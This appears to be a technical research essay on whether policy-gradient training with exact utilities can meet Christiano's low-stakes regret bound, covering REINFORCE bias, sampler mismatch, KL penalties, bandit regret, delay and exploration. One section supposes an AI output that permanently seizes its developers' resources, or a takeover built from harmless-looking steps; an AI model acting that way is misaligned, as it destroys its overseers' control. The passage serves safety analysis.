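Groups in which all the rewards are equal give no update. For a question with a 5% success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight are like this. Including them does not bias the average update, since their zeros belong in it. Some training methods discard them, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the comparisons in the remaining groups are then biased, with or without division by the standard deviation. If the trainer redraws answers to the same question until their rewards differ, a question with a 5% success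 rate gets about three times its proper weight, but if it moves on to another randomly chosen question, all questions keep their relative weights.

### When two programs disagree about the policy

REINFORCE also assumes that the output is sampled from the same policy whose log-probability the trainer differentiates. In current systems, one program generates text and another computes gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they round and add numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token.

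In the two-output example, suppose the trainer computes a probability of 0.1 for B but the sampler draws it with probability 0.08. With utilities of 100 and 101 and no baseline, the average estimate for B's logit is 0.92 × (−10) + 0.08 × 90.9, or about −1.9, so training makes B less likely even though it is the better output. With the expected utility as baseline, the average is 0.074, which is too low but has the right sign. Because the two probabilities differ, the baseline's contribution no longer averages to zero, so the choice of baseline affects the direction of training as well as the noise.

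*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests how much this mismatch matters by building a sampler that matches the trainer exactly. In runs with a 30-billion-parameter model and plain REINFORCE, the usual sampler worked at first, but after step 280 the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching sampler, the reward reached 0.753. Only the sampler differed between the runs, so the mismatch must have caused the collapse.

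Multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities corrects the trainer's token-by-token objective on average, but a few tokens on which the programs disagree sharply then dominate the update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that for one model this makes a bound on the squared error more than twenty times larger. Developers therefore cap the ratio, which reintroduces some bias. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), correcting token by token leaves a bias for whole answers even without a cap. However the gradient is corrected, training still improves the policy as the trainer computes it, while users get the sampler's version. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls this the deployment gap.

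### The optimum under a KL penalty

Many training set-ups also change the goal on purpose. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, `π_ref`, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of `log(π(y)/π_ref(y))` over the policy's outputs. It is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The goal becomes

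`Σ π(y) U(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))`

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of what maximises it. Define a new policy `π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z`, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Moving U(y) inside the logarithm turns the goal into

`β log Z − β KL(π, π_β)`

where KL(π, π_β) is the divergence of π from π_β. The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and is zero only if π equals `π_β`. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(U/β) and the results rescaled. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

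This policy does not maximise utility. For outputs worth 0 and 1, it gives the better one these probabilities:

| β | Reference probability 0.1 | Reference probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

As β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the best outputs that the reference policy can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. An output with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability at the optimum for every positive β.

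With a fixed β, even perfect training leaves a loss at every step, so the total loss grows in proportion to T. At β = 0.1 and a reference probability of 0.1, the loss is about 0.0004 per output. But if ρ, k and the unknown constant all equal 1, the total loss exceeds Christiano's bound after about six million outputs. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) likewise points out that an algorithm with very low regret on the penalised goal may not have the lowest possible regret on the original goal.

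Developers who know T in advance could set β proportional to 1/√T. A policy that always gives the best output incurs a penalty of β log(1/p), where p is that output's reference probability. Since `π_β` does at least as well on the penalised goal, it loses at most β log(1/p) in utility per step. The total loss from the penalty over T steps then grows only with √T, like the bound itself, as long as p does not become too small.

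Trainers usually add the penalty because reward models are unreliable on strange outputs. Liu and colleagues drop it when a program checks the answers, and exact utilities would remove that reason too. But a penalty can still help the optimiser. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend one whose reference the trainer regularly resets to the latest policy, so that good outputs do not become too rare to sample.

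## From single updates to a bound on total loss

An unbiased gradient points in the right direction on average at a single step, but Christiano's claim is about the total loss over all steps. For that, he relied on a theorem about gradient descent on convex losses. Zinkevich (2003) proved it in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* for problems such as factory and farm production, where people must decide what to make before they know what it will be worth.

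### The proof for convex losses

Let `w[t]` be the model's parameters at step t, `ℓ[t]` the loss at that step, and `g[t]` the gradient of the loss at `w[t]`. Gradient descent moves the parameters to `w[t] − η g[t]`, where η is the learning rate. If that point lies outside the set of allowed parameters, the algorithm takes the nearest allowed point instead. The comparator has fixed parameters u. The allowed set is convex and at most D across, and no gradient is longer than G. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook, gives a short proof:

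1. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so `ℓ[t](w[t]) − ℓ[t](u) ≤ g[t]·(w[t] − u)`.
2. Expanding the squared distance to u after the update gives `|w[t+1] − u|² ≤ |w[t] − u|² − 2η g[t]·(w[t] − u) + η²G²`. Moving to the nearest allowed point cannot increase this distance, because u is itself allowed.
3. Rearranging gives `g[t]·(w[t] − u) ≤ (|w[t] − u|² − |w[t+1] − u|²)/(2η) + ηG²/2`.
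4. In the sum over T steps, all the squared distances cancel except the first and the last. The regret is therefore at most `D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2`.
5. Setting η to D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes `DG√T`.

Whenever the model does much worse than the comparator, the update moves it closer to the comparator, and it cannot get closer by more than D overall. The G² term arises because `w[t]` must be chosen before the loss is known.

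If D and G are both 1, then over 10,000 steps η is 0.01 and the regret is at most 100. Zinkevich used a learning rate of 1/√t, which does not require knowing T in advance. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) restates the bound for this rate, which comes to 149.5 in this example.

No algorithm can improve on the √T in the worst case. Suppose a fair coin decides at each step which of two opposite directions lowers the loss. The learner's expected total loss is then the same whatever it does, but someone who saw all the tosses afterwards could pick the direction that came up more often. In 10,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 80, so the best fixed choice gains an amount of that order. Orabona uses this argument to derive a lower bound of about 0.35DG√T, which is 35 in the example.

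The proof also works with an estimate of the gradient, as long as the estimate is right on average given everything that happened earlier. Steps 2 to 4 use only geometry, so they hold for any vector used in place of `g[t]`. The parameters `w[t]` and u do not depend on the random draw at step t, so the estimate times (w[t] − u) equals, on average, the true gradient times (w[t] − u). The bound therefore holds for the expected regret, with G² now the average squared length of the estimate. If noise makes G² ten times as large, the bound in the example rises from 100 to 316.

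### Probabilities and parameters

To apply the theorem to a policy, one can treat its output probabilities as the parameters. The expected utility, `Σ π(y) U(y)`, is then linear in them, because each probability is multiplied by a fixed number. The loss is the negative of the expected utility, so it is also linear and therefore convex. The set of allowed probabilities is convex too, since any mixture of two policies is a policy.

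This only works because the policy chooses at random. If it chose between two outputs deterministically, some sequence of utilities would, at each step, give 0 to the output it chose and 1 to the other. Its total utility over T steps would be 0, while always choosing the better of the two outputs would give at least T/2. Orabona allows the utilities at a step to depend on the policy's probabilities and on all earlier draws, but not on the draw at that step.

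A network's parameters are not probabilities, and expected utility is generally not concave in them. Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses between outputs worth 0 and 1, picking the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected utility is 0.018 at θ = −4 and 0.5 at θ = 0. If it were concave in θ, its value at the midpoint, θ = −2, would be at least the average of these, 0.26, but it is 0.12. So the theorem does not cover even this one-parameter policy, let alone a neural network.

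### What the O(...) hides

Christiano's bound replaces the theorem's DG with ρ times an unknown constant. Suppose there are 10 possible outputs, 10,000 steps, and utilities between 0 and 1, so that ρ = 1 and a policy can lose at most 10,000. The loss that the bound allows then depends on the update rule and on how many outputs get a score.

Hedge is a simple algorithm for training when the utility of every output is available. It starts with equal probabilities. After each step, it multiplies each output's probability by exp(ηU(y)) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For a softmax policy with a separate logit for each output, this update is the natural policy gradient.

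For d outputs with utilities between −c and c, Orabona's bound for this update over T steps is c√(2T ln d). Adding the same number to every utility doesn't affect the update, because the rescaling removes it. Utilities from 0 to 1 can therefore be treated as running from −½ to ½, so the bound for 10 outputs and 10,000 steps is ½√(2 × 10,000 × ln 10), or about 107. When there are many outputs and steps, no algorithm has a substantially lower worst case.

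Exp3 adapts Hedge to training where only the sampled output's utility is available. It uses losses, defined here as 1 minus the utility. It divides the sampled output's loss by that output's probability, sets all other losses to zero, and applies Hedge's update to the result. Like the sampled natural policy gradient, this estimate is unbiased but noisy. For an output with probability p, the average of the estimate's square is the squared loss divided by p. Hedge's regret bound multiplies each of these squares by p, which cancels the division and leaves a sum of d squared losses. The bound becomes √(2dT ln d), or about 679.

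| Method | Scores seen at each step | Bound on total loss | Average per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the probabilities | all 10 | 224 | 0.022 |
| Hedge | all 10 | 107 | 0.011 |
| Exp3 | 1 | 679 | 0.068 |
| Tsallis-INF | 1 | 894 | 0.089 |

Tsallis-INF replaces Hedge's update with one that removes the logarithm from the bound. The resulting bound grows at the best possible rate, but with Orabona's constants it is lower than Exp3's only when there are more than about 55 outputs.

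Mei and colleagues showed that the natural policy gradient with sampled utilities can settle permanently on a worse output, so Exp3's guarantee is not obvious. In Exp3, however, sampling an output never makes it more likely, because its loss is at least zero and the other losses count as zero. The learning rate is also small, about 0.007 in the example. Orabona gets a bound that grows with T^(3/4) instead of √T from a cruder analysis, which mixes in some uniformly random choices to limit the noise. So an unbiased estimate is not enough for Christiano's bound unless its variance is also controlled. REINFORCE's estimates are bounded because it works on the logits, but expected utility is not concave in the logits.

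All these figures compare the policy with one that always gives the same output. M* responds differently to different inputs, so the comparison has to be with whole policies. If Hedge treats each of N policies as an option, its bound is √(T ln N / 2). A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent 2^(16 billion) policies, so the bound falls below T only after about 5.5 billion steps. Real networks learn from far less data than this count suggests, but the theorem does not explain why. When training sees only the sampled output's score, the bound also depends on the number of outputs, K. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, 2025) gives a bound of O(√(KT log N)) when feedback arrives without delay.

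The number of outputs matters for language models because they choose among some 10^470 texts even at a length of 100 tokens. If training could score all of these texts at every step, Hedge's bound over 10,000 steps would be about 2,326, less than a quarter of the maximum loss, because the natural logarithm of 10^470 is only 1,082. But if training scores only one text per step, no method can give a useful guarantee without further assumptions. Suppose one text is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and nothing indicates which one it is. The chance of finding it in 10,000 draws is at most about 1 in 10^466, so the policy almost certainly loses all 10,000 units.

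*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves a lower bound of √(TK)/20 for any algorithm, using utilities that are only slightly uneven. For 10 outputs and 10,000 steps this is about 16, well below Exp3's bound of 679, but it also grows with the square root of the number of outputs. Language models learn despite the number of possible texts because pretraining already favours sensible ones, and an update on one text also changes the probability of similar texts. Christiano's bound does not include the number of outputs, so it relies on something like this.

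### When earlier outputs change later scores

A model's outputs affect its later inputs and the value of its later outputs. The regret theorem allows for this because its proof takes the loss at each step as given, however that loss depends on earlier outputs. But whether a small regret means the model did well depends on what the scores measure.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret compares the learner with a competitor in a situation that could never occur. The competitor's loss at each step is calculated as if the learner had chosen all the earlier actions, rather than the competitor. A learner can therefore have low regret by making the losses high for every action. If some action gives every option a loss of 1 at the next step, a learner that repeats this action loses 1 at nearly every step, but so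 does each competitor, and the regret stays constant.

Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, the learner's total loss minus what the competitor would have lost had it acted from the start. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T if losses may depend on the whole past. In their proof, one particular first action leads to a loss of 1 at every later step whatever the learner does, and any other first action leads to a loss of 0 at every later step. A learner that chooses its first action at random from 10 has a 0.1 probability of choosing the bad one. Its expected loss over 10,000 steps is therefore about 1,000, although its ordinary regret is zero.

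With exact utilities, regret captures the whole loss, because the differences in utility add up, by the telescoping sum, to the real shortfall against M*. In the trap, the first action has an exact utility about 10,000 lower than the others, so the regret at step 1 includes the entire loss. But this also makes ρ about 10,000, which raises Christiano's bound, ρ√T, to a million. The learner can still fall into the trap, because it has to choose before it has seen a score.

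Arora and colleagues show how to limit policy regret when each loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. Their learner repeats each choice for a block of steps and learns from the block's average loss. Only the first m steps of a block reflect choices made in earlier blocks, so long blocks give a nearly fair comparison between actions. For a fixed set of actions, policy regret over T steps then grows as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million steps, compared with 1,000 if it grew as √T.

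Learning from exact utilities would need no blocks, because the utilities already include delayed effects. If effects last m steps and M* chooses well after any output, one bad output can lower the utility by at most m + 1. Arora and colleagues' assumption of limited memory therefore plays much the same role as Christiano's assumption of low stakes.

### A comparator that moves

The comparator u in the theorem is fixed, whereas Christiano's M* improves as the model trains. New inputs alone do not change the comparator, because a single policy can respond to both old and new inputs. This is why Christiano thought that changes in the inputs needed no separate treatment when stakes are low.

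One of Christiano's two replies to the problem of an improving M* is that similar methods can bound the regret against the best transformed version of the model. Swap regret, for example, compares a learner's results with those it would have had under one fixed replacement rule, such as giving B whenever it would have given A. Ten outputs allow 10^10 such rules, and a version of Hedge that chooses among them has a bound of about 339 instead of 107. To cover Christiano's case, one rule would have to turn every version of the model into its aligned counterpart. Such a rule might be very complicated, and the bound rises with the number of rules allowed.

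His other reply is that it would be enough to compete with a single model, the most capable aligned model at the end of training, although he expected this to be somewhat harder. The standard theorem would then apply if the loss were convex, and the utilities would no longer have to account for future improvements in M*. But the regret would also include all the loss that early versions of the model incur through lack of skill.

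The proof for unbiased estimates also requires the comparator u to be independent of the random draws made along the way, but which model counts as the best at the end depends on those draws. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* gives a bound for a variant of Exp3 that allows for this, even when losses depend on earlier outputs. In the example with 10 outputs, the bound is about 2,680, four times the figure for a comparator fixed in advance.

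A more direct approach is to let the comparator move and measure how far it goes. Its path length P is the total distance between its successive parameters. In the fourth step of the proof, the squared distances then no longer cancel completely, and each move adds at most its length times D/η. With the usual learning rate, the bound becomes `(D + P)G√T`. If P is known, a higher learning rate gives the better bound `G√(T(D² + 2DP))`. With D and G equal to 1 and 10,000 steps, the bounds are:

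| Path length P | Usual learning rate | Learning rate chosen for P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 173 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 458 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,418 |

Developers will not know P in advance, but Orabona describes an algorithm that comes close to the bound in the last column without it. The algorithm runs gradient descent with several learning rates in parallel and combines them with Hedge. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) shows that the dependence on P cannot be improved much. Its proof divides the steps into about P/D blocks and keeps the comparator fixed within each. Each block is then a new learning problem with its own square-root loss, and these losses add up to roughly G√(TDP).

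The distance that M* moves could be large. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 moves the model in the example by at most 0.01 per step, or 100 in total. If M* moved as fast as the model, P could also be 100, and the bound for the usual learning rate would exceed the maximum loss of 10,000. A higher learning rate gives a better bound for the same P, but it also lets the model, and perhaps M*, move faster. For the usual learning rate, the average loss is guaranteed to approach zero only if P grows more slowly than √T, so M* has to slow down over time. Christiano's replies avoid this condition by keeping either the transformation or the comparator fixed.

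The same problem occurs with sampled scores. If the best output changes S times and training receives one score per step, the variant of Exp3 has regret of order √(TKS ln(TK/S)). With 10 changes, 10 outputs and 10,000 steps, this is about 3,000, ignoring constant factors.

### Latency

Christiano's bound also grows in proportion to the latency k. Over a million steps, with ρ and the constant equal to 1, the bound on loss per step is 0.01 at a latency of 10 and 1 at a latency of 1,000, where it guarantees nothing.

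For convex losses, the theory of delayed feedback gives a better bound. If developers retrain a model after every 1,000 outputs, one can treat each batch as a single step with stakes of 1,000ρ, and a million outputs contain only 1,000 such steps. The regret is then of order 1,000ρ × √1,000, or about 31,600 when ρ is 1, so the average loss would be about 0.03 per output instead of 1. In general, a latency of k gives regret of order ρ√(kT) instead of ρk√T. Orabona shows that gradient descent with delayed gradients achieves this rate without batches, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

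How much delay increases regret depends on how the losses arise. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies the regret when losses can follow any sequence, but only adds to it when they come from a fixed random process. Even with arbitrary losses, the effects of delay and of seeing only the sampled output's score can be partly separated. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) compares an early bound of order √(kKT log K), for K outputs and a constant delay k over T steps, with the best possible one, √(KT) + √(kT log K). The second is smaller because delay no longer multiplies the regret from seeing only one score. With 10 outputs, a delay of 1,000 and a million steps, the early bound is about 152,000 and the best possible one about 51,000, ignoring constants.

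These results do not make Christiano's factor of k unreasonable. Levy also studies learners that predict losses from the input and the output, as a network might, and proves a regret bound for feedback that arrives in order. For a constant delay, the bound's delay term grows with k√T, as Christiano's bound does, which makes his goal no stricter about delay than Levy's result. The corresponding lower bound grows only with √(kT), so the factor of k might be an artefact of the algorithm or its analysis.

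If ρ is small, training can ignore a few very late scores without adding much to the total loss, because each affected output adds at most ρ. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* describes bounds of this type, in which the learner skips rounds with excessive delays. If experts took years to work out the utilities of 100 outputs among a million, developers could leave those outputs out of training and add at most 100ρ to the loss.

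### One output that could take control

Suppose ordinary outputs differ in utility by at most 1, but one output would let an AI system permanently seize its developers' resources, and everything at stake over a million steps is worth a million units. Then ρ is a million, and even with a latency of 1 the bound is a million times √1,000,000, or a billion, which is a thousand times the total at stake. A more careful proof would not help in general, because using this output once loses everything before training can respond. If the model had only a one in a million chance of producing it at each step, it would have a 63% chance of producing it at least once over the million steps.

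The theorem is about a model that acts first and is trained afterwards, so exact scores come too late to prevent a mistake that ends the training. Developers could block such an output if they could compute its utility before it took effect.

A takeover might also require a long series of steps that are harmless on their own. If an aligned model could undo the preparations at any time, the early steps would barely change the exact utility, and almost all the loss would come from the last one. The stakes would then be high even though the first 99 of 100 steps looked unimportant. If every step did a little permanent damage, each would have a slightly lower exact utility, and training could correct the behaviour along the way. Christiano's example of a world that changes only in small pieces is a case of this second kind, since no single piece makes ρ large.

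The regret bound can remain useful even when some outputs have enormous possible losses, if we know in advance which outputs those are. Orabona describes a version of Hedge for options with very different ranges of losses. It gives the options with the widest ranges very low initial probabilities, and its regret against a given option depends mainly on that option's own range. Suppose nine outputs have losses between −1 and 1, and a tenth has losses between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000. Over a million steps, the expected regret against any of the nine is then at most about 7,800. The algorithm initially gives the tenth output a probability of about one in a million, and it needs the scores of all 10 outputs at every step.

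Exact utilities could in principle supply those scores. But somebody would still have to list the dangerous outputs before training began, and finding them among 10^470 possible texts is a large part of the safety problem. The guarantee also holds only on average, so it permits a small chance of losing everything.

Christiano ruled out such disasters by assuming that the world is low-stakes. He did not claim that exact utilities would prevent them. He treated catastrophes as a separate problem, which he did not yet know how to formulate well. To address it, he had in mind methods such as adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that would make a model fail and train the model on them before they occur in use. He expected a good objective to help there too, because developers searching for failures need some way to recognise them.

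## Exploration: whether the best output keeps being tried

A policy trained from samples learns only about the outputs it produces. Christiano therefore wants the policy to act at random some of the time, which serves two separate purposes.

One is to make the scores well defined. The expected utility given an output y is an average over the occasions on which the model outputs y:

`E[u | y] = E[u · 1(y)] / π(y)`

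Here u is the utility that follows, and 1(y) is 1 if the model outputs y and 0 otherwise. If the policy never outputs y, both the numerator and π(y) are zero, so the fraction is undefined. Statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement that every option have a probability above zero. Defining the utility as what would follow if somebody made the model output y avoids the division, but it requires specifying what else in the world would be different.

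Exploration also has to supply data. An output with a probability of 10^-30 satisfies positivity, but the policy would need about 10^30 draws to produce it once. A softmax policy always satisfies positivity, because exponentials are never zero. Whether it produces the best output often enough to learn from it depends on the update rule.

### How training can settle on a worse output

Mei and colleagues studied a setting close to Christiano's, but with a single input. There are a few possible outputs, each with a fixed utility between 0 and 1. At each step, the policy draws one output and the trainer sees that output's exact utility, so the only randomness is in which output is drawn.

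Suppose two outputs have utilities of 1 and 0.9 and start out equally likely, and the learning rate is 1. If the trainer used both utilities at every step, the natural policy gradient would multiply the odds of the better output by e^0.1 each time. After 100 steps the odds would be about 22,000 to 1.

With sampled utilities, the same method often fails. Suppose the first draw is the worse output. The update divides its utility by its probability, so its logit rises by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and its probability rises to 0.86. If the policy draws it again, the probability rises to 0.945, then to 0.978, and so on. The chance of drawing only the worse output for ever is

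`0.5 × 0.858 × 0.945 × 0.978 × … ≈ 0.391`

In about another 6% of runs, the policy draws the better output first and the worse one second. By then the worse output has a probability of only 0.12, so dividing by that probability raises its logit by 7.6, and the policy never draws the better output again. At least 45% of runs therefore end on the worse output, although every estimate was unbiased and every utility exact. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy can end on any output this way with positive probability, however poor the output is.

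The ordinary softmax policy gradient multiplies each update by 1 minus the probability of the sampled output, so its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. It can also begin with a run of bad draws, but such runs eventually end. For the same two outputs, these are the chances that the policy has drawn only the worse one so far:

| Steps | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
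|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.147 |
| 1,000 | 0.391 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.391 | 0.0002 |

Mei and colleagues prove that the ordinary method converges in probability to the best output, meaning that the chance of falling short of it by more than any fixed amount tends to zero.

A good baseline would prevent the natural policy gradient's failures. With a baseline of 0.95, drawing the worse output makes it less likely, and drawing the better output makes it more likely. Mei and colleagues show that any baseline between the best and second-best utilities leads to the best output with probability 1. The variance of the updates still grows without limit, so high variance alone does not explain the failures. Developers with exact utilities could find such a baseline if they had few enough outputs to score them all.

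If the baseline is higher than every utility, each output becomes less likely whenever the policy draws it, so the policy keeps shifting between outputs. Exp3 in effect uses a baseline of 1, and its small learning rate keeps the resulting loss low.

### How fast a policy can safely commit

Mei and colleagues introduced the committal rate to separate the safe methods from the unsafe ones. It measures how quickly a policy's probability of producing an output a approaches 1 if the policy happens to draw a at every step. The rate is the largest power α for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps. It is 1 for the ordinary policy gradient and infinite for the natural policy gradient, where 1 − π(a) shrinks exponentially.

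A method that is certain to find the best output must have a committal rate of at most 1 for every worse output. Two simple cases show why. If the chance of drawing something else at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of drawing only a for N steps is

`1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1)`

which tends to zero. If the chance of drawing something else is 1/(t + 1)², the corresponding product never falls below one half. The policy then has at least an even chance of never trying anything else again.

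A method that commits slowly to bad outputs will usually commit slowly to good ones too, because it can't distinguish them in advance. Mei and colleagues prove a trade-off: a method can either reach the best output with certainty, with a shortfall per step that shrinks no faster than 1/t, or converge faster but sometimes to the wrong output. The theorem applies to methods that have the same committal rate for the best output and at least one other, and that make the best output at least as likely after drawing it every time as after any other sequence of draws. The natural policy gradient with the well-chosen baseline avoids the trade-off because its committal rate is infinite for the best output and zero for the others.

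For Christiano's bound, certainty costs little in the long run. If the shortfall at step t is about 1/t, the total over a million steps is about 14, far below √T, which is 1,000. A good output that starts out rare is a bigger problem. Suppose one output is worth 1 and the other 0, and training uses the ordinary policy gradient with a learning rate of 1. The average number of steps until the better output has a probability of at least one half is roughly:

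| Its starting probability | With exact gradients | With sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 506 | 1,160 |
| 0.000001 | 500,000 | 1,160,000 |

Until then, the policy loses nearly one unit of utility per step. In the second row, these losses add up to most of the utility available in a million steps.

Developers can also run a fast method several times and keep the best result. If half of all runs fail, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is about one in a thousand. Mei and colleagues, who regard PPO as a relative of the natural policy gradient, suggest that this is why PPO users often need to try several random seeds.

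### Later results on the learning rate

The 2021 analysis did not cover noisy rewards. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) showed that the ordinary policy gradient still converges to the best output when rewards are noisy, using a small constant learning rate and no added exploration. As the policy settles, its updates get smaller, so their noise shrinks along with the progress they make. The probability of each output also falls no faster than about 1/t, where t is the number of updates, so the policy keeps trying every output.

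Their proof needs a very small learning rate, below about 0.00007 in an example with four outputs. *Small steps no more* (2025) removes this condition and proves that the policy converges to the best output with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, as long as no two outputs are equally good. Because the steps shrink, the logits of all the outputs would stay finite if the policy drew a single output for ever. The other outputs would then keep probabilities above some fixed level, so the policy would have to draw them again. A longer argument rules out that the policy alternates for ever among worse outputs while neglecting the best.

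The same paper shows that this guarantees little about any particular run. The four outputs were worth 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with a little noise. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly found the best output. At a rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from it after a million steps, when the runs ended, and at 1,000, three in ten were. These runs had become almost certain to choose a worse output. The theorem guarantees that they would eventually recover, but Christiano's bound includes everything lost before then.

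The learning rate therefore matters for regret. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found a sharp threshold in the learning rate for two outputs, proportional to the gap between their utilities. Regret always grows only with log T below this threshold, but can grow as a power of T above it. With more outputs, the learning rate also has to fall in proportion to their number. By one version of their result, with ten outputs and a learning rate above about 0.37, regret on some problems eventually grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), which is faster than the √T in Christiano's bound.

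Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves logarithmic regret for any number of outputs, if the learning rate is at most

`Δ_min² / (120 Δ_max log(TK))`

Here K is the number of outputs, and Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps in value between the best output and a worse one. The small learning rate keeps the best output's logit from falling far below the others early on. If the best of ten outputs is worth 1 and the rest 0.9, the learning rate limit for 10,000 steps is about 0.00007. At rates this low, the bound on the loss falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 100 million steps, even if the bound's unknown constant is 1.

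Lattimore calls the dependence on Δ_min² "disappointing" but has evidence that it is real. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore's earlier study of a continuous-time version, gives a counterexample in which one output is best, one is slightly worse and the rest are worth nothing. If the learning rate is a large enough multiple of Δ_min², the policy loses an amount proportional to Δ_min at every step, even over long periods. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), also in continuous time, proves that the policy converges at any constant learning rate, but proves logarithmic regret only when the rate is at most of order 1/K.

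All these regret results allow for noisy rewards. Exact utilities would remove that noise, but not the randomness from sampling outputs. If developers could score every output, they could also calculate the gaps in utility between outputs, which a safe learning rate depends on.

### Reaching the states that matter

In tasks with many steps, the policy has to reach a situation before it can try anything there. Suppose a lock has 20 steps with ten possible outputs at each, only one of which is right, and any mistake ends the attempt with no reward. A policy that chooses at random and learns from returns needs about 10^20 attempts to get its first reward.

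*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) lists this exponential growth as a general weakness of policy gradient methods that always start from the same state. The usual theorems avoid it by assuming training can start from a wide range of states. In the lock, an attempt that starts at the last step succeeds one time in ten, so an agent could then learn that step first and work backwards. *Curious Explorer* (Miani, Parton and Romito, 2021) explains why visiting a wide range of states matters so much to these methods. The objective weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so choosing better actions in a rarely visited state hardly changes the objective, even if the best policy would pass through that state every time.

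Miani and colleagues add that the assumption rarely holds in real problems. It fails when learning is online, as in Christiano's proposal, because nobody can restart the world from a state of their choice. PC-PG instead builds up coverage by keeping a collection of earlier policies, using them to reach many different states, and continuing training from there. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Agarwal and colleagues prove that it needs a number of samples polynomial in the size of the task.

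Exact utilities make the lock much easier to open. The right output at the first step scores 1, because M* would open the rest of the lock. The policy finds that output after about ten attempts. Once it has learned to repeat that output, it needs about ten more attempts to find the next one. It can therefore find all 20 in roughly 200 attempts, plus the repetitions needed to make each step reliable.

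Christiano's bound also requires less coverage than the usual theorems. The telescoping sum adds up losses only in states the model reaches, so poor choices in a state it never visits don't add to the regret. A state that comes up ten times in a million steps can add at most 10ρ, even if the policy never learns what to do there.

### Adding exploration on purpose

The simplest way to keep trying every output is to choose one uniformly at random in a small fraction ε of steps. Suppose one of ten outputs has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. With ε at 0.01, the random choices alone lose about 9,000 units of utility over a million steps, well above √T, which is 1,000 when T is the number of steps. With ε at 0.001, they lose about 900, and the policy still tries each output about 100 times. For the loss to stay within Christiano's bound, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/√T or faster.

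Some developers avoid the lasting loss from exploration by training a random policy and then switching off the randomness before use. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) studies this practice. With a lot of noise, training improves a policy that differs from the one people will use, while very little noise slows learning and can leave it stuck on a poor solution. Christiano's training continues during use, so switching off the randomness completely would also mean losing the data it provides.

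Sampling text uniformly at random would produce almost nothing but gibberish, so a language model has to explore by sampling from the distribution it has already learned.

### What language models find by sampling

The closest existing experiments train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The score for the final answer is exact, and the model has to find correct solutions by sampling. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of eight samples has only a 0.8% chance of containing a success, while a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

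Researchers use this difference to test whether training finds anything new. They sample k answers to each problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one answer is correct. With k = 1, this measures how reliably the model answers correctly, and with large k it shows which problems the model can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Training apparently made the models more reliable at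 producing solutions they could already find, but made some rare solutions even rarer.

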